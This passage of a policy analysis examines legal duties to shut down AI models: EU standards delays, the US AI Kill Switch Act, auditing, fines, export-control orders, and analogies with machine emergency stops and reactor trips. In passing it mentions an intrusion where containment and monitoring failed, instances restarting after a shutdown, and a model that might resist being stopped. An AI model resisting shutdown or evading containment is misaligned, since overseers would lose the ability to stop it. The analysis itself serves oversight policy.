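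The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes a little further. Its signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. Like the companies' own safety frameworks, the code sets no time limit for stopping a model and no test of whether every instance has stopped. The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but following it does not bring a presumption of conformity, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note last updated on 21 October 2026.

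The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also made the AI Office, part of the Commission, solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. These should include the main chatbots. The office can now order a company to withdraw or recall such a system, and penalise it up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It must ordinarily send the company its preliminary findings before ruling that a breach has occurred, so the procedure works better against a persistent offender than in an emergency.

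### How the standard fell behind

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission asked them for the standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, 14 months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal. Despite the early start, the drafters missed the April 2025 deadline.

The committee at first put human oversight in the same document as logging and transparency. A comment period on that draft closed in November 2024, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS. In the month of the original deadline, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes about the committee's work, warned readers to expect delays. The Commission revised its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which the committee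 also missed.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still see each draft before public consultation. If the consultation produced a positive result, the bodies would skip the usual formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. A flaw in the stopping clause found during the consultation could therefore remain in the published standard, which gives legal protection to companies that follow it.

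The committee also divided the combined draft. In March 2026 it registered a new Part 3, which then covered both transparency and human oversight, according to ISS (2026). By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed three separate parts, one of them only for human oversight. The German standards body published the human oversight draft on 7 August, five days after Article 14 was originally due to apply, and took comments until 7 October, according to the entry for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

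The draft's table of contents, also from DIN, lists clauses on several subjects that the American bills leave out: the "reaction timeframe", cases where a human cannot technically intervene in real time, and the transition to a safe state. The timeframe comes under risk management, so each provider will probably have to set a suitable time for its own system instead of meeting a common limit. That would make sense for a document which, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, is not specific to any sector, since a recruiter can wait a minute for ranking software to stop but an engineer with a failing pump may not be able to.

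The clause on real-time intervention may be the most relevant to frontier models, given the warning at NIST's workshop that agents could fail faster than people can react. The safe-state clause is about a page at most. A standard for individual AI systems is unlikely to cover how a developer can find every instance of a model across four clouds, so even a good final version would leave much of the problem of shutting down frontier models unsolved.

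By late October the committee had finished one harmonised standard, on quality management, and was still working on the others, according to the European Parliament. The European Ombudsman has noted that the Commission must verify that a standard satisfies the law before citing it in the Official Journal, so the oversight standard will still need this check after CEN and CENELEC publish it. On 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

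### Complying without the standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a missing standard does not suspend the legal duty it supports. If Article 14 applied today, a provider would have to design its own means of stopping the system, test it, and describe in its technical documentation how the design meets the Act's requirements. For most systems in Annex III, the provider does the conformity assessment itself whether or not a standard exists.

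For some other systems, a missing standard makes compliance more expensive. A provider of biometric identification systems can assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards, but must pay an outside assessor if none exist. Some product laws likewise let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following standards. Under the Omnibus, the maker of an AI product can use that option only if it has applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A delay to a single standard, such as the one on human oversight, could therefore force manufacturers to pay for an outside assessment even if the committee had finished all the others.

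Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write the technical requirements itself, as common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. The Commission must also not expect to cite a suitable harmonised standard within a reasonable period. The missed deadline seems to satisfy the first condition, but whether the second is met is debatable, because the committee has promised to finish in 2026. Companies that follow common specifications get the same presumption of conformity, and those that don't must show that their own solution is at least equivalent. In July the Omnibus listed common specifications among the documents that were late.

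The Commission would also have had to settle the technical questions that had delayed the committee before it could write them. That might have been manageable for a stop control alone, because the Commission could have required each provider, in a few pages, to set a stopping time, justify it, and demonstrate the safe state in a test.

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, published its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) to give providers practical recommendations until the harmonised standards are approved. ISO and IEC are also preparing guidance on human oversight. Neither document will give providers a presumption of conformity.

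*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess Article 14. This is convincing for much of Article 14, which also requires that staff stay aware of their tendency to trust machines too much. Inspectors have no simple way to measure that awareness. The stop control is easier to test, though deciding whether the resulting state is safe takes knowledge of the particular workplace.

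### The postponement

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 14 was due to start applying. It moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also transferred machinery to a separate law, which the Commission must amend to include equivalent requirements.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it wanted the duties to begin a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than certain final dates. Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates, so Article 14 will apply in December 2027 even if the standard is still missing, unless legislators postpone it again. Fixed dates are the better choice because, under the original plan, each month of delay in the committee could have delayed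 the law by another month, up to the final date.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. She wanted the standards and guidelines in place first. According to the Omnibus's recitals, keeping the original date would have significantly raised the cost of compliance. A provider that designed its own controls in 2026 might have had to rebuild them a year later to match the standard.

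Civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package of changes, saying it weakened digital rights, and TRT World mentions reports that large technology companies had lobbied for looser rules. Companies had known about Article 14 for two years. Those that prepared on time gained little by doing so, and job applicants and others affected by these systems will wait longer for the article's protection.

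The delay also creates an awkward incentive, because many of JTC 21's members work for companies, and companies got more time to comply when the committee ran late. There is no sign that anybody deliberately stalled, and CEN and CENELEC took unusual steps to speed up the work. The prospect of a later date does not seem to have stopped it. In December 2025, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) predicted that the package would have no significant effect on the work, and the oversight draft came out eight months later.

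A less obvious drawback is that high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore still be selling it in 2030 without the stop control that Article 14 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Other providers may lose the exemption when they update their software, but the Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

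The case for delay is strongest where a missing standard would have forced companies to use outside assessors, whom national authorities had also been slow to approve. It is much weaker for the stop control, which most Annex III providers could have built and tested themselves. Legislators could have let the simpler duties begin on time, but they postponed all the high-risk requirements.

### What the delay says about the duty

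The legal duty seems to have prompted the standard. JTC 21 wrote the draft in response to the Commission's request, and an annex matches the draft's clauses to the Act. But a legal duty was not enough by itself. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, yet by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for those duties. The high-risk standards had a formal request, a deadline and a committee to write them. An American legislature that wanted a shutdown standard would need to arrange something similar, as the AI Kill Switch Act partly does.

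The postponement suggests that legislators who had passed Article 14 before its standard existed were unwilling to enforce it without the standard. It does not show that the article is unworkable without one, because no provider has yet had to comply with it. The European Union also blamed late national authorities for the postponement, and its reasons concerned the high-risk rules as a whole.

Until enforcement begins, nobody can know whether regulators will accept a control that only corrects a system, how slow a stop they will tolerate, or whether authorities in different countries will agree on what is safe. The answers may come slowly even after December 2027, because at first regulators will be able to test only new or significantly redesigned systems against Article 14.

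## Checking and enforcing a duty that has no standard

An American regulator could face such questions much sooner. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law, staff at the Department of Homeland Security would have to judge within months whether each company's shutdown capability was good enough. Although the bill gives them plenty to work with after a shutdown order, it gives them very little before one.

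### Proof before and after an order

After an order, the company must confirm that it has complied. The bill before the US House of Representatives then requires the Secretary to verify this through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Telemetry is data that a system reports automatically while it runs. Anadolu Agency points out that the government would have no direct access to the developer's servers. Inspectors would therefore depend on the company for most of what they saw.

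Before an order, the company only has to maintain the capability. It does not have to file a plan, hold a drill or demonstrate anything. The Secretary could issue subpoenas, take testimony under oath and open an investigation, but an official would first need a reason to suspect a problem. An emergency could therefore be the first time anyone outside the company saw the switch work. California's November recommendations avoid this by requiring large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, CalMatters reported.

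### What each kind of check can establish

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it can stop every instance of its model within 30 minutes. The easiest check is self-certification, in which an executive signs a statement that the claim is true. The signature identifies someone to hold responsible, and it deters some false claims because lying to a federal agency is a crime. But the executive may sincerely believe the claim even if the control has never worked.

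Publishing the claim would give it more force in California. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). A developer that put the 30 minutes in its framework could be in breach if it took 40, which gives its lawyers a good reason to leave the number out.

In a document audit, an outsider reads the inventory of instances, the contracts with cloud providers, the staff rota and the records of earlier drills. This can reveal a missing piece, such as a cloud contract that does not oblige anyone to act at night, but it cannot reveal that a script which looks correct fails when run.

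An announced drill tests the written shutdown procedure, but it also lets the company put its best engineers on shift and fix problems the day before. Volkswagen went further when it programmed its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. A first drill should still be announced, because customers who depend on the model need time to prepare.

An unannounced drill also tests whether the person with authority answers the phone, and whether staff can authenticate an order they did not expect. But it cuts off real users without warning. A developer could reduce the damage by drilling on a small dummy model that uses the same gateways, clouds and scripts. That would test the procedure fairly well but would not show whether it works on 10,000 instances under load.

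Continuous telemetry would give the regulator a live count of running instances. It is the only one of these checks likely to reveal an instance that restarts a week after the shutdown. But it does not show that the company can shut instances down, and the count will probably omit any instance the company's software has lost track of. Cloud providers' billing records would be a useful cross-check, since a provider that charges for each hour of chip time has its own reasons to count accurately.

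| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Who is responsible for the claim | An honest mistake |
| Document audit | Whether plans, contracts and staffing exist | Controls that fail in use |
| Announced drill | Whether the controls can work, and how fast | Poor readiness on an ordinary night |
| Unannounced drill | Whether staff and controls work without preparation | Rare faults, and problems of scale if the drill is partial |
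| Continuous telemetry | What is running, including after a stop | Whether a stop would work; instances missing from the inventory |

Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. A control that fails at random in 5% of uses has a 0.95^*n* chance of passing *n* drills in a row. That chance first drops below 5% at 59 drills, so a regulator would need 59 clean drills to be 95% confident that the failure rate was under 5%. Ten clean drills rule out only failure rates above about 26% with the same confidence. A company that drilled every month would take almost five years to reach 59, and by then it would have replaced much of the software. Engineers can test single steps daily, such as closing a gateway to a dummy model, and would find most faults sooner that way.

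The regulator cannot determine from any of these checks whether 30 minutes is fast enough. Until a rule or standard sets a limit, an inspector can hold the company only to its own claim.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

California has begun to decide who may do the checking. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for independent verification organisations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers do not have to hire these organisations. Applicants must describe the methods they propose to use, and the agency must have a procedure for removing organisations that break the rules.

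The more ambitious draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined in July would have created a seven-member state commission. The commission would have written minimum standards for checking compliance with state law and stricter ones for companies that wanted to show they exceeded the law's requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about so many industries, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. Legislators dropped the commission, and the agency will now consider existing standards and convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

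The Chamber was probably right about expertise. But it was using the difficulty of writing standards to oppose a body that would write them, after it and other business groups had opposed an earlier auditing bill partly because AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. California now has a procedure for approving auditors but nothing specific for them to test a shutdown against.

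The more familiar problem is that auditors may depend on the companies they assess for income. SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The organisation may still want to please the company in the hope of being hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's new register of auditors, raised the same conflict in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

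According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and OpenAI paid for the credits. The findings were hardly flattering to OpenAI, so company funding does not automatically lead to a favorable report. But OpenAI, as the company being investigated, could have limited the investigation by paying for less of it.

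There is good evidence that the payment arrangement matters. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, some factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. California's expert panel recommended that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Anthropic has also proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators.

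Assigning auditors may work less well for AI. Many firms can measure the smoke from a chimney, but few can test a frontier model, so a state might have only two or three auditors to choose from. Gujarat's auditors also had a legal pollution limit to compare their readings with.

Auditors also need access. SB 315, a bill Illinois legislators passed in May, would give annual auditors all the materials they reasonably need. The auditors would mainly check whether a developer had complied with the bill and followed its own framework, so a developer whose framework omitted shutdown times could pass. According to UA.News, California's report recommends sufficient access to the models and unredacted findings for state regulators.

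Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is less of a worry for shutdown than for most AI safety questions. As models improve, it gets harder to work out whether one could help someone build a weapon, but timing how long its instances take to stop doesn't get much harder, unless the model resists.

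### Fair notice

Suppose the rule requires a company to be able to shut its model down "promptly", a drill takes six hours, and the Secretary fines the company. The company would probably argue that it had no fair notice. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law must give people a reasonable chance to know what it forbids, and must not be so vague that officials can enforce it as they please. Courts apply this less strictly to businesses facing civil fines than to people facing prison. A company that plainly breaks a rule also cannot defend itself by showing that the rule is unclear in other cases. A company with no working shutdown mechanism would therefore almost certainly lose, while the company that took six hours would have a real argument.

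*General Electric v. EPA* (1995) shows how that argument might go. The Environmental Protection Agency had fined the company $25,000 over its handling of toxic chemicals. The federal appeals court in Washington, which would also review shutdown orders, accepted the agency's interpretation of its rule but cancelled the fine because the company could not have known of that interpretation in advance. The first developer to take six hours to shut down a system might similarly avoid a fine, but later developers would know how the duty had been interpreted.

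Cybersecurity offers the closest precedent, because the Federal Trade Commission has punished "unfair" data security for years without a detailed standard. After hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times, an appeals court in 2015 let the commission's case go ahead, finding that the company had fair notice that its security might be illegal. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the commission's order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable security programme, finding it too vague to enforce because it did not tell the company what to do. The government can therefore punish conduct that is plainly inadequate, but will find it harder to get a court to enforce a demand for an "adequate" shutdown capability.

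The Secretary could give clearer notice in the binding rule, although 90 days is very little time to publish a draft and consider comments. Voluntary guidance can also help give notice.

Companies could also challenge how the Secretary filled the gap. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, though they respect discretion that Congress has clearly granted. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" but does not mention defining "shut down". If the rule required companies to stop every instance, including training, within 30 minutes, a company could argue that the Secretary had rewritten the statute. The government would reply that the power to require a capability includes the power to specify it. That reply seems strong for the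 time limit, because the ability to stop a model is little use if it can take indefinitely long. It seems weaker for training, which the bill leaves out of its list. One sentence authorising the Secretary to set time limits and test procedures would prevent most of this litigation.

### The tugboats without radios

Victims of an AI incident could sue the developer for negligence even without a shutdown statute. Following industry practice would not by itself protect the developer. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held a tugboat owner liable for not equipping its tugs with working radios, even though most of the industry didn't do so either.

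In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges up the coast from Virginia to New York when a gale struck and two of the barges sank. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and other tugs on the route had heard them and taken shelter. The only radios on the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were the captains' private sets, which were broken.

The trial judge found that radios had become customary on tugs. On appeal, Learned Hand rejected that finding but still held the owners liable. He wrote that an industry's custom is often a fair measure of reasonable care but never the final one, and that "courts must in the end say what is required."

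An AI developer therefore could not defend itself just by proving that none of its competitors held unannounced drills, though it could offer this as evidence and might persuade a jury. Hand's reasoning also depended on radios being cheap, reliable and easy to buy by 1928. A timed drill on a hosted model fits that description reasonably well, but chips that stop unless the authorities send them a message every minute do not, because nobody has put such a system into service. The case supports holding a developer liable for skipping a simple precaution, but not for failing to invent a new one.

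SB 813 takes a similar approach to audits. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. A developer that passed the audit could still lose if the standard was too weak.

A serious limitation of negligence law here is that somebody has to suffer harm first. The victim must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented it. Hugging Face would struggle to prove that a faster off switch would have helped in July, since nobody at OpenAI had noticed that anything needed to be switched off.

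### What the fines would deter

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could fine a company even if no one had been harmed. The maximum would be $2 million a day for an ordinary violation, such as lacking the shutdown capability, and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The Secretary would first have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider its good faith, its record and whether it reported the violation itself.

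Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The ordinary maximum would be about 1% of a day's revenue, and the emergency maximum about 11%.

These percentages do not show that the fines are too small, because a company deciding whether to build a shutdown capability would compare the fine with the cost of building it. A fine of $2 million a day adds up to $730 million a year, which would pay for many engineers and drills. That should persuade a company that expects to be caught. But with no routine test, a company might not expect that, and a fine deters far less if the chance of paying it is, say, one in fifty.

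It is more doubtful that the fine for disobeying an order would deter a company. Suppose the model ordered to shut down brings in 40% of Anthropic's revenue, or $74 million a day. Obeying would cost the company up to that amount, less whatever it saved on computing or kept by moving customers to its other models, while the fine for disobeying would be at most $20 million a day. If fines were the only penalty, disobeying would be cheaper whenever a shutdown cost more than $20 million a day.

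The company would have reasons to obey besides the fine. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue, and executives who defied a judge's order could go to jail for contempt. Cloud providers and employees might refuse to keep the model running, and victims could sue over any harm it caused in the meantime.

The penalty is badly designed for emergencies, though, because it accrues by the day. A company that finished a shutdown four hours late would face the same maximum as one that finished 20 hours late on the same day, so once it was late, it would have no financial reason to finish before midnight. An hourly penalty would suit the danger better.

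A fixed penalty also takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies covered. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the bill's threshold, earns about $1.4 million a day, so the ordinary maximum would exceed its daily revenue. The European Union's penalty for the AI systems its AI Office supervises adjusts for company size because it is capped at 5% of average daily turnover. For Anthropic, that cap would be about $9 million a day.

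The 30-day cure period could weaken the fines considerably. A trivial violation, or one caused by a "technical defect", would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovery. This is sensible for drills, because fining companies for faults they find and fix would discourage testing. But the bill does not define a technical defect, and most failures of a shutdown control could qualify. The exemption also applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. If a bug left a model running on one cloud for a week after an order, the company could argue that it had committed no violation because it fixed the bug within 30 days. And since the period starts at discovery, a company that never tested its controls would find few defects, so the period would rarely start. Legislators could fix both problems by excluding emergency orders and starting the period when the company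 should have found the defect.

A company could also challenge how the Secretary imposed the fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud in its own hearings, because the accused had a right to a jury trial. A company would probably claim the same right, but it might not succeed, because the decision still allows agencies to decide some kinds of cases themselves.

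### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

The Commerce Department had no shutdown statute to rely on when it acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without first proposing a rule or inviting comments. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

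The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals from everywhere. It is also doubtful that using a hosted model is an export, because the user receives answers but not the weights. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The government could argue, however, that a foreign rival can learn to imitate a model by asking it enough questions. Legion Legaltech, an outside company, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

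The two sides also disagreed on the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It had received no written details of the government's concern. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that the government had assessed the risk itself, but that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

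The dispute ended in negotiation, without a ruling from a neutral body. DW reported that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic made commitments that included proactive security work. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that it is still unclear how much diligence the government expects from a developer. Other companies therefore learned that the government could withdraw a model, but not how to avoid that.

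Anthropic obeyed within hours although it disagreed with the order. Executives have a strong incentive to obey export law, because a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison. The AI Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalties of its own.

The bill's conditions for an order, which include a report to Congress, would improve on the June procedure. But the bill would not repeal the export powers, so an administration that wanted to avoid these conditions could send another letter instead. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the government before releasing a model.

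### Mistaken and abusive orders

The bill's rule that a company must obey an order first and argue afterwards is probably constitutional. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, because the danger justified acting first and the operator could get a prompt hearing. The mining law and the AI bill both set a five-day deadline for responding to a request for relief.

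The Court also relied on the mining law's fairly specific criteria, which reduced the risk of a mistaken closure. The AI Kill Switch Act offers less protection against such mistakes because it defines loss of control so broadly. Since the Secretary's silence would count as a refusal, the company might also have to go to court without being told why it was refused. California's proposal would make mistaken orders less likely by setting a higher burden of proof, and its rule for withdrawing orders would shorten any that were issued.

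A mistaken order could do a lot of damage. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and its relations with the United States, argues that the June order hurt people who were using the models to protect their systems from cyberattacks. The bill does not compensate a company or its customers if an order turns out to be wrong. Compensation could make officials too cautious in a real emergency, but a published review of every order, as California proposes, would at least expose poor decisions.

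Abuse is harder to guard against than error. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He gave no estimate to support this, but the June case makes the worry reasonable. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate blacklisting, and that the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the order. A company might suspect from this that the order was a punishment, although it isn't proof, so a court should be able to see the evidence quickly.

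Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would decide on a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The bills are reasonably clear about who decides, since the federal bill names the Secretary and California's would let the state step in if the developer failed to act. The federal bill also lists four abilities to shut off but leaves the broadest undefined. The objection still mostly holds for when a shutdown is justified. A commentary in CyberScoop similarly complains that the federal bill gives CISA "far too much discretion" over what counts as a risk. The proportionality clause would limit how severe an order could be, but a judge would have little basis for ruling that no incident had occurred.

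### Servers in other countries

An American developer can usually stop a hosted model from the United States, wherever the chips are, but checking that it has done so is harder. The bill lets the Secretary investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law", which gives an American inspector no right to enter a data centre in Norway, for example, without Norway's consent. The Secretary would have to rely on remote data and what the cloud provider reports, or ask the Norwegian authorities to inspect the site.

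A foreign developer could also fall under the bill if it earned enough from its model. The government could fine it and collect if it had property in the United States. Otherwise, the government could try to get American networks and cloud companies to block the service. Blocking would keep most American customers away from the model, but it would not stop an agent abroad from attacking American computers, because an order works only on people who are able and obliged to obey it, as with open-weight models.

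Frequent use of the shutdown power could shrink its reach. The June order cut off British users without warning, and Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* treats that as a reason for Britain to worry about relying on American technology. CyberScoop's commentary reports that European governments and companies are already developing alternatives to American suppliers. Customers who switch to non-American developers will be using models that an American shutdown order is less likely to reach.

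## Emergency stops in machinery, reactors, trading and rockets

Other industries have had legal shutdown duties for decades. Companies that make or run factory machines, nuclear reactors, trading software and rockets must be able to stop them, and engineers in most of these fields can look up detailed requirements for an adequate stop. Still, two of the best-documented failures happened at companies already under such a duty: the owner of the Salem nuclear plant in 1983 and the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

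### Machinery: three ways to stop

The EU's Machinery Directive requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop device, usually the mushroom-shaped button described in the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)*. The directive exempts hand-held machines and machines where a stop device would not reduce the risk. The device must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. It must stay engaged until someone releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

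The Directive also covers machines that work together. If a conveyor feeds a press and would be dangerous to leave running, the stop control on the press must stop the conveyor too. None of the American AI bills clearly requires a shutdown to also stop programs that an agent has launched or jobs it has scheduled.

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), gives the engineering detail for machines driven by any kind of energy. If a production line has several stop buttons, the designer must decide which part of the line each one stops and make that clear to the person pressing it. The standard also sets a minimum reliability. Under the method most designers use, the stop function must average fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, or less than one in 38 years of continuous use.

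Like the AI bills, the Directive and ISO 13850 set no stopping time in seconds. Separate standards for particular machines set those times. European standards for circular saw benches, for example, generally require a brake that stops the blade within ten seconds. AI standards could follow the same structure, with general requirements for every shutdown control and separate time limits for particular systems, such as a shorter limit for an agent with hacking tools than for a homework chatbot.

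IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three categories of stop, according to the equipment maker Schneider Electric. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately, so the machine comes to rest without control. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the controls bring the machine to rest, then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

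Cutting the power immediately would be dangerous on a large saw whose motor is also its brake. The heavy blade would coast, perhaps for a minute or more, and a worker who heard the motor stop might reach in. A category 1 stop brakes the blade before cutting the power. Industrial robots can stop this way too. According to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of ABB's manual for a robot controller, a category 1 stop halts the robot with its motors and cuts their power after about one second. Some machines need power even when still. A crane that lifts steel plates with an electromagnet would drop its load if the emergency stop switched off the magnet.

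According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a category 2 stop is not acceptable when there is danger, because the motors still have power and a fault could set them moving again. The same categories would help with AI. Immediately killing a model's processes resembles category 0. Killing them after ordinary software has finished or reversed a half-completed prescription resembles category 1. Closing a company's gateways but leaving the model loaded on the chips is closer to category 2.

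Machine designers treat an emergency stop as a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure", which adds to the guards and sensors that should prevent the accident. A shutdown switch for AI would likewise back up containment and monitoring, the two safeguards that failed in the Hugging Face intrusion.

The first Machinery Directive dates from 1989, and the European standards bodies published EN 418, the forerunner of ISO 13850, in 1992, just before the Directive began to apply. They were probably able to do this in time because factories had used emergency stop buttons for decades, so the committee mostly had to agree on existing practice. Manufacturers who follow ISO 13850 get a presumption of conformity only while the EU's Official Journal cites it, according to the Irish edition, NSAI's *Safety of machinery* (2015).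 The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Directive, keeps that arrangement, according to EUROGIP and ETUI's *Machinery from the Directive to the new Regulation* (2023).

### How a reactor trips

A nuclear reactor must be able to stop without waiting for a person. Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, and engineers call their sudden insertion a trip or a scram. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type in the United States, electric current holds the rods above the core. Circuit breakers trip the reactor by cutting the current, so the rods fall into the core under gravity. A power cut also releases the rods, which moves the reactor towards a safe state.

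The General Design Criteria, which US regulators adopted in 1971, require a reactor's protection system to act automatically when a disturbance threatens the fuel. The system needs enough duplicate parts (redundancy) that no single failure disables it, and operators must be able to test it while the reactor runs. The duplicates must be independent, so that a fire or a maintenance job does not disable them all. According to a summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), designers must also use different kinds of components where practical (diversity), and the system must fail into a safe state or another acceptable one. Another criterion separates the protection system from the controls that run the reactor day to day.

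These are functional requirements. According to NRC guidance, another rule provides the detail by incorporating two standards by reference, IEEE 279 from 1971 and IEEE 603 from 1991. The IEEE has since revised IEEE 603, but the rule incorporates the 1991 edition.

The regulators also published a list of safety questions for which they had not yet developed specific requirements. One, according to the NRC text, was the possibility of "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements". If two breakers each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail only once in a million attempts. But if the same neglected maintenance has worn out both, the second breaker adds almost no protection.

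Listing the gaps openly was a good way to write a rule before all the engineering was ready, and an agency regulating AI could do the same. But gaps can last, and the list was still in the criteria in August 2026, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, which republishes federal rules.

A reactor must still be cooled after a trip to keep it safe, because the fuel produces about 7% of its full heat immediately afterwards. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 tripped correctly when the earthquake struck, but three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

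### Fifteen years of argument and two failures at Salem

By the late 1960s, engineers were asking what would happen if a routine disturbance, such as the loss of a pump, required an emergency shutdown of a reactor and the shutdown failed. In 1973, regulators set the objective that such an event should have serious consequences outside the plant less than once in ten million years of a reactor's operation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* compares this objective to a speed limit without speedometers, because nobody could measure whether a reactor met it.

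By 1978, estimates of how often a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail ranged from 3 to 110 per million attempts, according to the NRC's 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*. The estimates depended partly on whether analysts counted the navy's reactors and which failures they left out. Operating experience could not settle the question, because a regulator would need about 100,000 shutdown attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 30 per million. At ten attempts a year, one reactor would take 10,000 years to reach that number.

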